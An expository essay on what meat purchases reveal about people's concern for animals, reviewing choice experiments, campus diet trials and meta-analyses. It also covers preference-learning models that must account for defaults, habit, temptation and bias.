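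Health beliefs probably matter more in some places than others. Food Manufacture's *Ethics alone don't sell* (2026), a trade article about the European market, lists perceived shortcomings in taste and health among the obstacles for plant-based meat. At UCLA, 59 per cent of the students who hadn't tried the mince thought it was healthy, so health can't have put many of them off. Students who ordered it again found it more delicious and satisfying than those who stopped after one try. But they also ate less beef, pork and poultry, and about a quarter of them ate no meat or only fish, so taste may not be what brought them back. The two groups had similar views on the mince's healthiness and carbon footprint.

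The remaining reasons concern meat itself. *Attachment to meat* is a bond with eating meat that goes beyond finding it tasty. Someone attached to meat would miss it even if another food had the same flavour. Peacock cites research on this attachment to argue that price, taste and convenience don't fully explain what people choose. In the Korean survey described earlier, people who felt they depended on meat were less likely to plan to cut down. Identity could have a similar effect. A man who thinks of plant-based burgers as food for vegetarians may not want to be seen ordering one, however good it is.

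Attachment and identity are evaluations, so they can't be dismissed as noise. If the Thursday shopper wants real chicken because her mother cooked it every week, she may well stand by that on reflection, and it would then be one of her values alongside her concern for the birds. She may not stand by a preference that comes only from embarrassment at being seen with the substitute. The choice experiments and UCLA sales figures above can't show that attachment explains people's choices, because they don't separate it from distrust, habit or a lack of interest in trying something new. Attachment scales often include pleasure in eating meat, so they partly measure taste as well.

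### Whether anyone has tested equal products

Critics of Peacock's review say it refutes a view hardly anyone holds. Bruce Friedrich founded the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to meat. In a reply in the online discussion *Price taste and convenience competitive plant based meat*, he agrees that the strong hypothesis is indefensible but defends two weaker claims: plant-based meat will stay niche unless it competes on price and taste, and sales will rise "quite a lot" if it does. In Sentient Media, Chris Bryant, who studies alternatives to meat, calls Peacock's hypothesis "a narrow interpretation".

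Peacock answers that people in the field do talk as if they held the strong view, and quotes Friedrich's 2019 remark that plant-based meat could compete on all three factors and "just remove animals from the equation altogether". Abraham Rowe, a colleague of Peacock's, adds that calling the factors "necessary but not sufficient" means little until someone says how much they contribute. The weak view is almost the same as the strong one if they contribute 90 per cent of what is needed, but different if they contribute 5 per cent.

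The critics' better point is that no product in these studies clearly matched meat on price, taste and convenience. Peacock cites restaurant sales of Impossible burgers, which made up about 15 per cent of burger sales at Burger King and about 20 per cent at the Umami Burger chain. Friedrich points out that they cost 43 per cent more than ordinary burgers at Burger King at the time, and 37 per cent more at Umami Burger. Peacock also cites Ikea's plant-based hot dog, which cost no more than the meat one and made up about 8 per cent of hot dog sales. Friedrich doubts that it tasted as good, because no common plant-based hot dog came close to the meat version in a separate tasting.

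Plant-based meat's problems with price and taste had only partly eased by 2026. Food Manufacture reports that the price gap with meat has narrowed considerably but that plant-based meat still often costs more. According to FoodNavigator's *Meat alternatives are too niche* (2026), taste and texture remain a key reason consumers aren't taking up plant-based meat.

Friedrich also finds it remarkable that so many people, from 11 per cent in Carlsson's study to 66 per cent in one of Miller's countries, hypothetically chose a product that doesn't exist yet and that people doubt could taste as good as meat. If people doubted the product, those who chose beef were mostly judging the plant-based meat they already know, and their choices don't show how they would weigh an equal product against an animal's life.

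## Changing moral views and watching what people eat

A choice shows how much weight a person gives to something only if she had it in mind and believed it was relevant. This condition applies to every inference so far. If people never think about cows while choosing between beef and a plant-based burger, their choices don't reveal how they weigh a cow's life, even if the two burgers match in every respect. Likewise, a shopper who buys chicken without thinking of the bird hasn't judged its life unimportant.

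The earlier rule for prices, which sets *t* (for the flavour) against *a* (for the bird), can include this condition. Let *m* be the share of *a* that counts when she chooses, from 0 if the bird doesn't cross her mind to 1 if she considers it fully. She buys chicken when

*t* − (*m* × *a*) > price of chicken dinner − price of bean dinner

If *m* is 0, she buys the same dinners whether *a* is 10p or £10. The value of *m* can be low even when she thinks of the bird, because she may believe it lived well, or that one pack more or less makes no difference to any farm.

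### When not thinking about the animal is a choice

People have some control over what they think about. *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021), a review, cites research in which people deliberately avoided information about farm animals' welfare and admitted it when asked. If the shopper does this, her inattention is partly her own doing, because she has a fair idea of what she would learn about broiler farms and prefers not to learn it. Her purchases then reveal something about her priorities, even if she never thinks about the bird while shopping.

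But avoidance is also a sign of concern. Mathur and colleagues presume that people avoid the information because they expect it to upset them, and it would hardly upset someone who didn't care. So a shopper who avoids it probably has an *a* above zero.

What a shopper eats may also affect her beliefs about chickens. In an experiment that Mathur and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assigned people to eat beef or nuts. Afterwards, those who ate beef rated cows as less capable of suffering. The shopper's sincere belief that chickens feel very little could likewise be a result of buying chicken rather than her reason for buying it.

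An observer can't separate these influences by watching ordinary shopping. A more promising method is to remind people of the animal, which should raise *m*, and see whether they eat differently.

### Two experiments in philosophy classes

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tried this in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, with 1,332 students enrolled. For one week in 2017, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. The meat groups read an article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and got a link to an optional 11-minute film with footage from factory farms.

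The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The students didn't know anyone would examine their purchases, so they had no reason to choose food to impress a teacher.

The three researchers had made different predictions. Cokelet and Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because in earlier research philosophy professors had condemned meat eating more than other professors did but reported eating about as much of it.

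Schwitzgebel turned out to be wrong, and the team ran a second experiment in 2019. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes it. This time all 730 students in the analysis discussed meat, and about half of the groups watched the film in class. The comparison group was 226 students who weren't taking the courses. The table gives the share of purchases containing meat, counting only purchases of at least $4.99, which leaves out many snacks and drinks.

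| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, discussed meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| 2017, discussed charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| 2019, discussed meat and saw the film | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| 2019, discussed meat without the film | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| 2019, not taking the courses | 52.0% | 53.0% |

In the 2017 experiment, the share was 47 per cent in the first two weeks after the class and did not appear to rise later. The researchers estimate that the effect lasted at least several weeks. They had hoped to follow students for a year or more in the second experiment, but the pandemic prevented it.

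The class also changed what students said. In 2017, 43 per cent of those who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29 per cent of those who had discussed charity. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to about 45 per cent, as many students cut down a little. The fall was almost exactly what it would have been if the extra 14 per cent had all given up meat (0.86 × 52), but the researchers searched the receipts and found only one student who seemed to have become a vegetarian.

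As in the surveys, people's moral views were only weakly related to the meat they bought (a correlation of −0.13 in 2017). In 2019, students who saw the film were no more likely to call factory-farmed meat unethical than those who didn't (51 against 56 per cent), yet their meat purchases fell further. The film may have made meat less appetising, which would lower *t* and leave *m* and *a* unchanged. The gap could also be due to chance, because the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught, far fewer than they expected.

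Students may also have been responding to each other. At the end of each 2019 class, the teaching assistant left the room so that students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39 per cent pledged, but the figure ranged from 5 per cent in one group to 79 per cent in another. In one room, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. The teaching assistants' diets seem to have mattered less. All the assistants who taught the meat classes in 2017 were vegetarians, while most in 2019 weren't. In 2019, students cut back by similar amounts whether or not their assistant was vegetarian.

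It is hard to tell whether students in these classes avoided the meat groups' film to protect themselves from it. Only a third of the meat groups watched the whole optional film in 2017, but many students were probably just skipping homework, since only a quarter of the charity groups watched theirs, which was about hunger relief. When the assistants showed the meat groups' film in class in 2019 and invited anyone who wished to leave, one student did, though some others closed their eyes.

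There are two reasons for caution about how much less meat the students ate. In 2017 the researchers also gave them $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes, and 10 per cent of each group chose a vegetarian or vegan meal. This isn't strong evidence against an effect, because the same proportional change in the odds as in the receipts would have raised that share only to about 12.5 per cent, too small a difference to detect reliably with 373 vouchers. Also, many meat-free purchases over $4.99 were expensive coffees or bags of snacks, so some students may have skipped a meal on campus and eaten meat somewhere else.

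### A lecture and a pamphlet

*Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) followed students for much longer. Five of ten economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles heard a 50-minute talk on the effects of meat on the climate and health, and the other five heard one on economic inequality. The researchers tracked more than 100,000 meals that 213 students bought in the college dining halls. Students who heard the talk on meat became 5.6 percentage points less likely to choose a meat dish, relative to the other group. Poultry and fish accounted for most of the fall, so students weren't simply swapping beef for chicken.

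The effect seemed to grow from 4.6 points in the first year to 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third, but much of that growth came from students leaving the college. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the figures were 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7, and the differences between years could easily be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and colleagues write that, in an earlier analysis of the first year, meat purchases drifted back to about their old level by the end of the year. The three-year analysis, which adjusts for the student, date and time of each meal, found no such return.

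Price and cooking can't have held these students back. According to Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time*, the halls always offered plant-based meals and charged the same for them. But the researchers assigned whole classes to the talks, so the results depend more on the ten classes than on the 100,000 meals. The classes that heard the talk on meat were also eating somewhat less meat beforehand.

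The talk changed what students ate for years, but it was about climate and health, so it can't show how much they cared about animals. In *Changing Hearts and Plates*, Haile, Jalil and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly by giving students pro-vegan pamphlets about animal welfare and tracking about 200,000 meals. They found no statistically significant long-term effect overall. During the first semester, men chose poultry and fish slightly less often (by 2.4 points) and women chose beef slightly less often (by 1.6 points), but these effects disappeared.

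The length and setting of a message probably matter more than its topic. When the Riverside classes spent 50 minutes on animals, meat purchases fell by about as much as they did after the talk on climate and health. That talk took up a whole class, while a student can read a pamphlet in a few minutes or throw it away. The results therefore don't show that students care about the climate and their health but not about animals.

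### Pooling the trials

*Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined the results of trials of such attempts. It included only randomised trials that measured what people ate or bought at least a day after the attempt began. Each trial needed an untreated control group and either at least 25 people per group or at least ten clusters, such as classes. The paper covers 41 studies from 35 papers, which tested 112 interventions on about 87,000 people.

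Each effect is a *standardised mean difference*, the difference between the treated and untreated groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the number of meat meals people eat in a week has a standard deviation of 4, an effect of 0.07 means about one fewer meat meal every three and a half weeks, and an effect of 0.03 means about one fewer every two months.

| Trials | Estimates | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
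|---|---|---|---|
| All meat and animal products | 112 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Those appealing to animal welfare | 65 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| Those appealing to the environment | 28 | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
| Those appealing to health | 30 | 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.17 |
| Separate trials on red and processed meat only | 25 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.38 |

The larger effect on red and processed meat is weak evidence of concern for animals because those trials didn't measure other meat. Green and colleagues think people probably replaced some of the beef with chicken or fish. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results lowers the overall average effect from 0.07 to 0.01.

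The pool includes the Occidental talk and the pamphlets but not the Riverside classes, presumably because the researchers there couldn't fully randomise students. If each purchase counts as a separate yes-or-no outcome, the 2017 class had an effect of about 0.13 on the same scale, which is small but around four times the average for appeals to animal welfare.

The earlier review by Mathur and colleagues was much more encouraging. It combined 100 studies of appeals on behalf of farm animals and found that people who received an appeal were on average 1.22 times as likely to respond as hoped, such as by eating less meat or planning to. If 40 per cent of people responded that way without an appeal, about 49 per cent would with one. The reviewers found no sign of publication bias but warned that most of the studies were short and relied on people's own reports.

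Mathur worked on both reviews, so a difference in outlook probably doesn't explain the gap. Green and colleagues attribute it mainly to their stricter entry rules. When they added 22 studies that had narrowly failed those rules, the average effect rose from 0.07 to 0.20. They also note that in one earlier meta-analysis, nine of the ten largest effects were on attitudes or intentions, and the tenth came from a study that wasn't randomised.

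*Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) describes three experiments with a 20-minute film about health, the environment and animals. Even very large changes in what viewers intended to eat didn't change what they ate. In the first experiment, the researchers took steps to stop people from giving the answers they thought were wanted, and asked them 12 days later what they had eaten.

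The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two reviewers to assess the meta-analysis by Green and colleagues. Both praised its transparency but were critical overall, according to a summary by Reinstein, Capitán and Jané (2025). An unnamed reviewer, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* (2025), considered the statistics strong but objected that the search for studies relied on earlier reviews and Google Scholar instead of the usual research databases. Jané (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, objected that Green and colleagues excluded small studies, used only one outcome where several were available, relied on guesswork in calculating effects, didn't seriously check for bias and handled missing data poorly. For example, when a paper reported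 only that an effect wasn't significant, without enough information to calculate it, they recorded the effect as 0.01.

Green (2025) replied in *Author's response to Unjournal evaluations of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat"* that the field contains tens of thousands of very different papers, so a standard keyword search would have taken enormous effort and found little. Of the 985 papers the team screened, 73 per cent came from earlier reviews. Green regards the strict inclusion criteria as the main protection against bias, considers the team's judgement calls defensible, and encourages critics to redo the analysis with the published data.

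Some of those judgement calls may have lowered the average. A missing result entered as 0.01 might really have been 0.10, and the small studies that were left out tend to report larger effects. But that is partly because small studies that find little effect often go unpublished, so including them wouldn't necessarily make the average more accurate. The criticisms don't make it likely that the typical appeal has a large effect, but they are a good reason not to read much into the gap between 0.03 for animal welfare and 0.09 for the environment, especially as the confidence intervals overlap.

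### What a small effect can mean

A trial measures how much eating changes when *m* rises. That change depends on more than *a*, so the figure of 0.03 alone does not show how little people care about animals.

Suppose that before a message, 100 shoppers' leanings towards chicken are spread evenly over a range centred on zero. Half of them buy it. The message makes the bird count for more, by the rise in *m* times *a*, and anyone whose leaning was smaller than that switches to beans. The number who switch is

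100 × (rise in *m* × *a*) / width of the range

Three very different groups of shoppers would then produce the same result:

| Explanation | *a* | Rise in *m* | Width of the range | Shoppers who switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They care little about the bird | £0.70 | 1 | £10 | 7 |
| The message is weak | £7.00 | 0.1 | £10 | 7 |
| Other drivers outweigh their concern | £2.80 | 1 | £40 | 7 |

Shoppers who get the weak message care ten times as much about the bird as those who care little, but someone who saw only the sales would treat the two groups alike.

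To find out whether a message is weak, researchers need to measure *m* as well as meals. They could ask a random sample of customers, just after they pay, whether they had thought about the animal. If most say yes but still buy as much chicken as before, the message reached them, and either they care little or something else outweighs their concern. If most say no, the trial hasn't tested their concern. The documentary was evidently strong enough to change people's plans, but they may have forgotten it by dinner time. Researchers could test that by giving half of the viewers a brief reminder at each meal.

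Researchers also need to separate reminding people from persuading them. An argument like Rachels's can change what a student cares about, so her new diet may reveal little about her old values. A photograph of a cow beside the beef dish contains no argument, so any change in her order is better evidence of concern she already had. Mathur and colleagues report that such reminders seem to reduce meat consumption consistently. Some of the evidence, however, covers only what people say they would eat. In a French experiment described in *Consumers' Attitudes towards Animal Suffering*, emphasising a cow's slaughter lowered people's stated willingness to eat beef.

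If a message works better once other drivers, such as price, are removed, those drivers may have been outweighing people's concern. In the trial *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)*, regular meat eaters received free meat substitutes for four weeks, along with recipes, success stories and information on the benefits of eating less meat. They had been eating about 130 grams of meat a day. Compared with a control group, they ate 63 grams a day less after four weeks, and still 39 grams less after eight, when the free supply had ended. This is far more than information alone usually achieves, but free food might have done the same without any message. Researchers could give one group the message, another the free food, a third both and a fourth neither, then test whether the message makes more difference to people who also get the food.

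Baptista, Garnett and Öström, in *How can consumer science help the foodservice industry replace meat?*, conclude that labels and information in restaurants and canteens usually influence people who are already cutting down on meat, and often only while the labels are up. People who eat the most meat hardly react. They may care less about animals, or they may care as much as other people do but like meat too much to change their order.

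Many trials are also too small to detect a modest effect. In the meta-analysis, the studies that randomised individuals had a median sample of 132 people. With two equal groups, a trial of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5. Detecting an effect of 0.07 would take about 3,200 people in each group, and an effect of 0.03 about 17,400. According to the online summary *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, 95 of the 112 results in the meta-analysis were not statistically significant. Samples this small would lead to that even if many of the interventions had a slight effect.

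Short trials can mislead in either direction. A one-week trial could miss people who need a month to learn to cook beans or break a routine, or it could record a burst of enthusiasm that soon fades, as the effect of the pamphlets did. An effect that seems to fade may also have lasted. In *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, a trial with French university students, those who had taken a pledge were no longer ahead of the control group three months later, but both groups were eating less meat than at the start. As in the German diary trial, taking part may have been enough to make the control group cut down. To find out, researchers would need to track the meals of another group without telling its members what the study was about, as they did at Riverside.

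## Building a model that infers preferences from meals

Each experiment described so far changes one driver and records what happens to people's meals. A preference learner can combine several such results for the same person in one model to estimate how much each driver contributes. The Thursday shopper always goes to the same supermarket, so the example here is an invented diner whose lunches an observer can follow from one canteen to another.

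### From percentages to pounds

The diner always chooses between a meat dish and a bean dish.

| Setting | Picks meat | Odds of meat | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual canteen, meat is the default | 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| Usual canteen, no default | 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| Unfamiliar canteen, no default | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| Unfamiliar canteen, no default, meat costs £1 more | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

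Percentages are awkward to compare because they bunch up near 0 and 100. A push that moves an undecided diner from 50 to 75 per cent would move one who is already at 90 per cent only to about 96. The last column avoids this by using *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(share of meat lunches / share of bean lunches)

Log-odds of zero mean he picks the two dishes equally often, and positive log-odds mean he picks meat more often. In the standard *logit* model of choice, a push of a given strength adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever a person starts, so an observer can find the size of each push by subtraction. The default adds 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10. Being in his usual canteen adds 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69, which the observer attributes to habit. Without the default or his usual canteen, his log-odds are 0.41.

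Charging £1 more for meat takes away 0.41 (0.405 before rounding), which gives the observer a way to turn log-odds into money. A learner that reads the first figure as pure preference concludes that he values meat over beans at

2.197 / 0.405 ≈ £5.40 a meal

A learner that removes the default and habit first gets 0.405 / 0.405, or £1.

The method works only if the diner varies his choices. If he picked meat every time, the log-odds would be infinite, and the observer would know which dish he preferred but not by how much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a related result about people who are learning to choose well. If an observer knows only that their choices become nearly as good as the best available, the observer can in general work out their favourite option in each situation but can learn nothing about how they rank the rest.

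### Testing the assumptions behind the £1

The £1 figure is more reliable because it is the price gap at which the diner picked each dish half the time. The £5.40 figure comes from extending a straight line far beyond any price he has faced, and it assumes that he responds to prices in his usual canteen as he does in the unfamiliar one.

Estimating both figures precisely would also take many lunches. Even with 800 in each setting, more than three years of working days, the 95 per cent range is about 75p to £1.55 for the £1 figure and about £3.60 to £10.60 for the £5.40 figure. A real observer would have to pool many diners, and the resulting average might not describe any of them.

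The 0.69 may not be habit either. The diner may know from experience that his usual canteen cooks meat well and beans badly, so part of the 0.69 could be a judgement about the food. Serving the same recipes in both places would remove that explanation. He might also make fewer random choices in a place he knows, which could raise his log-odds from 0.41 to 1.10 even if his £1 preference stayed the same and habit played no part.

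Raising the price of meat by £1 in the usual canteen, still with no default, would help separate these explanations. If habit is a constant push, he should pick meat 67 per cent of the time. If he is only more consistent, he should pick it 50 per cent of the time, because at that price he is indifferent. If habit stops him looking at prices, he should stay at 75 per cent.

### Adding a dish that tastes the same

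Suppose the unfamiliar canteen replaces the beans with a plant-based dish that tastes exactly like the meat and costs the same. If nothing else mattered to him, he would pick each dish half the time, as with the equal burgers discussed earlier.

If he picks meat 35 per cent of the time, the log-odds are ln(35/65) = −0.62. Dividing by 0.405 gives about −£1.50, so something other than taste counts against meat, and the canteen would have to make meat about £1.50 cheaper for him to choose it half the time. The reason could be concern for animals, but it could also be his cholesterol, the climate, curiosity about a new product or a wish to impress a colleague.

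If he picks meat 75 per cent of the time, something other than taste favours meat, and it is worth about £2.70 to him. He might distrust processed food, want the protein he believes only meat provides, or be attached to eating meat as such. He could also care about animals, but less than he cares about these other things, so neither figure isolates how much animals matter to him.

Comparing the new dish with the beans seems to give the value of taste as well. In the 35 per cent case, the diner prefers meat to beans by £1 and the new dish to meat by about £1.50. If the new dish and the beans differ only in taste, then the taste of meat is worth about £2.50 to him. In the 75 per cent case, the same sum implies that he values the taste of beans £1.70 more than the taste of meat. That is possible, but he is more likely to be wary of imitation meat in a way he isn't wary of beans. A model with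 only a few terms will count that wariness as taste unless the observer adds a separate term for it.

The observer could isolate his concern for how a chicken lived by offering him a choice between the same dish made with chicken from one farm or another, as in the earlier comparison of two packs.

### People who give in to temptation

The canteen model treats each push as constant, but a temptation gets stronger as the food gets closer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models this effect. Simulated people walk around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures how impatient the person is. Psychologists call this *hyperbolic discounting*.

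Some invented numbers show how it can reverse a choice. Let *k* be 1. A doughnut gives a woman 10 units of enjoyment at once. The café gives her 4 at once and another 12 a step later, when she feels well fed. She starts three steps from the doughnut shop and four from the café:

doughnut: 10/4 = 2.5

café: 4/5 + 12/6 = 2.8

So she sets out for the café. Her route takes her past the doughnut shop, and at its door the comparison changes:

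doughnut: 10/1 = 10

café: 4/2 + 12/3 = 6

She goes in and buys a doughnut. Someone who foresaw this would take a longer route to avoid the shop.

In one test, Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips by the same person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The model put the probability that the person prefers the café at 0.59. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the person prefers doughnuts, and could explain the café trip only as a random error.

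A probability of 0.59 is only a little better than a coin toss, and it depends partly on the observer's starting assumptions. It is higher if the observer assumes that random slips are rare. People can also take a strange route for other reasons, such as avoiding doughnuts or heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it is closed.

The researchers also asked 120 people to explain such routes. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. But the person taking the routes was imaginary, and participants had already seen two trips suggesting that this person liked the café. The experiment shows that people reason much as the model does, but not that this reasoning is right.

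The order of a person's actions can therefore reveal something that a count of her meals doesn't. A shopping app might record that the Thursday shopper put lentils in her basket on Monday and swapped them for chicken on Thursday evening. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, mention a similar pattern among Netflix users, who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. Still, people can add something to a list without committing to it, so the list may show what they would like to be seen choosing.

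### When eating more is a good sign and when it isn't

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could refill the bowl because the guest seems to love crisps, or move it away because the guest can't stop.

Their model, which they designed for social media, splits a person in two. "System 2" looks ahead and wants a certain amount. "System 1" reacts to whatever is in front of it. After each handful, there is a probability *p* that System 1 reaches for another before System 2 has a say. If the guest wants *n* handfuls on average, the expected number eaten is

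*n* + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The second term is what she eats after she has had enough. Suppose she wants five handfuls, each worth 2 to her, and every handful she eats, wanted or not, subtracts 1 (for the calories, say). With *p* at one half, she eats six handfuls, for a net value of 4 (5 × 2 − 6).

The host then buys a different brand, and she eats 11. There are two ways this could happen:

| Reason she eats 11 handfuls | Handfuls wanted | *p* | Net benefit to her |
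|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the new brand more | 10 | 0.50 | 9 |
| The new brand is harder to stop eating | 5 | 0.86 | −1 |

A host who counts handfuls can't tell these cases apart. In the second case, System 2 might well keep her away from the table next time, so the guest who eats the most crisps at one party may avoid them at the next. Meat may work in a similar way for some people who are trying to cut down. A man who eats a great deal of bacon at hotel breakfasts could be doing so because he keeps none in the house.

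The model treats System 2's wishes as the person's "actual" preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this is a choice of perspective. The count of handfuls is no evidence for it, and a guest who thinks parties are for overeating might reject it.

### Comparing quick choices with slow ones

The Facebook audit mentioned earlier is the best large-scale evidence that the speed of people's choices affects what an algorithm learns about them. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) begins with an experiment in which 981 people were asked to choose four films from a set apparently recommended by strangers. The researchers assigned the strangers' names at random, so the names carried no information about the films.

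Participants who had five minutes and a fast-moving clock were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone of their own race and gender, compared with 1.4 points for those who had 15 minutes. A recommendation algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked films from people's own group 2.7 places higher, compared with about one place for an algorithm trained on the unhurried choices.

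A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. Neither the rushed nor the unhurried participants showed a statistically significant bias, and the estimated bias was slightly smaller for the rushed ones. But the algorithms trained on their choices still favored the participants' own group, by 3.3 places for the rushed data and 1.9 for the unhurried data. An algorithm that averages over many choices can pick up a tendency too small to detect in the choices themselves.

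For the audit, 662 American Facebook users rated how much they wanted to see posts in their feeds. At the same rating, a post by a friend of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than one by a friend of another race. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap among 200 users was 1.11 places. The researchers detected no gap in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, and the American data rule out a gap of more than about 0.2 places. This may be because people choose friends more slowly than posts, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways, and the researchers couldn't inspect either.

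Agan and colleagues found some evidence against the earlier worry that people hid a bias when rating posts. They asked 50 of these people what they thought the study was about, and nobody mentioned race.

The ranking may also reinforce the behaviour it learns from. For a subset of users, friends of their own race had written 45 per cent of the posts they most wanted to see, 51 per cent of the first ten posts in the feed, and 60 per cent of the last ten they had reacted to. Similarly, a meal-ordering app could put chicken first because a shopper often orders it, and she could then order it more because it comes first.

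Agan and colleagues suggest correcting for this by comparing a more automatic behaviour with a less automatic one. Suppose that the invented diner can also order lunch online the day before, and that he orders meat 70 per cent of the time when he does (log-odds 0.85), compared with 90 per cent at the counter (2.20). The gap of 1.35 is a sign of bias at the counter. But removing all of the bias requires knowing how much of it remains in the online orders:

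| Share of the counter's bias that remains online | Bias at the counter | Meat share with no bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 70% |
| A quarter | 1.80 | 60% |
| Half | 2.70 | 38% |

The diner prefers meat in the first two rows and beans in the third, although his orders are the same in all three. Kleinberg et al. make the general point that behaviour less prone to bias may still be biased, and that inferring what lies beyond the data requires a psychological theory. Ordering a day ahead could introduce its own bias, since people may order the lunch they think they should want.

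### How a known bias can help

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with many kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and tested how well an observer could work out what each simulated person wanted. They found that how hard biased people are to learn from, compared with rational ones, depends on whether the observer knows about the bias.

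When the observer knew the type and strength of people's irrationality, most types could make their preferences easier to infer than those of perfectly rational people. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whether or not they cared about speed, so their driving revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Short-sighted drivers pulled out to overtake only if they cared enough about speed, so watching them gave the observer about half of the available information.

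Defaults could help in the same way. Suppose one diner prefers meat to beans by 10p and another by £5. If neither ever chose the dish he liked less, both would always eat meat, and an observer couldn't tell them apart. But if both are known to accept a default unless it leaves them more than £2 worse off, making beans the default would show the difference, because only the first would switch to beans.

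When the observer instead treated the bias as random noise, its inferences could be so bad that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better. For the canteen, this suggests that a rough correction for the default is better than none. But Chan and colleagues studied only simulated people, whose true preferences they had set themselves, and nobody can look up a real diner's preferences in this way.

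An observer who doesn't know the bias could try to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated people and a neural network in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit. One of their methods starts with tasks where the observer already knows what the person wants. A canteen could do something similar with bottled water, by making the more expensive of two identical bottles the default and seeing how often the diner takes it. That would measure how strongly defaults affect him when the cheaper bottle is clearly the better choice. The observer would then have to assume that defaults affect him as much with hot lunches as with water, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

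In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study which biases an observer can detect. They model a person who keeps trying options, notices how each turns out and increasingly picks whichever seems best. Suppose the chicken is good on 60 per cent of days and the beans on 80 per cent, but a diner remembers half of his bad lunches as good ones. He will think the chicken is good 80 per cent of the time and the beans 90 per cent. He will then order exactly as an unbiased diner would in a canteen where those were the true figures, so a record of his orders alone, however long, can't show whether he is biased.

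*Confirmation bias* is different because it depends on what the person already believes. A diner who overlooks bad lunches only when they come from a dish he trusts may settle permanently on the worse dish. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect this bias by making the trusted dish fail several times in a row. An unbiased diner gives up on the dish, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The stale popcorn experiment used much the same logic. The same test can fail to reveal a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs, and it is still unknown whether an observer could ever detect confirmation bias without intervening.

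### Too little discounting and too much

A learner that treats bias as noise corrects too little for it, so its estimates always err in the direction of the bias. In the usual canteen, where the default and habit both push towards meat, it overstates the diner's preference for meat by about £4.40. Suppose he had instead worked at a company where beans were the default and had got used to eating them. With the same £1 preference for meat and equally strong pushes towards beans, he would eat meat 20 per cent of the time, and the learner would infer that he preferred beans by £3.40. Morewedge and colleagues give a similar example from retirement saving. People save more when deductions come out of future pay rises than when they come out of current pay, so an algorithm would infer different preferences from the two schemes.

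The error shows up when the setting changes. The learner that attributed the 90 per cent entirely to preference would predict 90 per cent meat in the unfamiliar canteen, where the diner picks it 60 per cent of the time. With the £1 surcharge, it would predict 86 per cent when the actual figure is 50. Its forecasts for the usual canteen would be perfect, so tests there would not reveal the error.

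*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in AI models. The researchers estimated each AI model's preferences from its answers to questions designed to elicit them, then had it play economic games. In every game, the AI models earned more for themselves than their estimated preferences predicted. The predictions failed even though the study allowed for imperfect decision-making, so adding a bias term to a preference model doesn't guarantee that it will work in a new setting.

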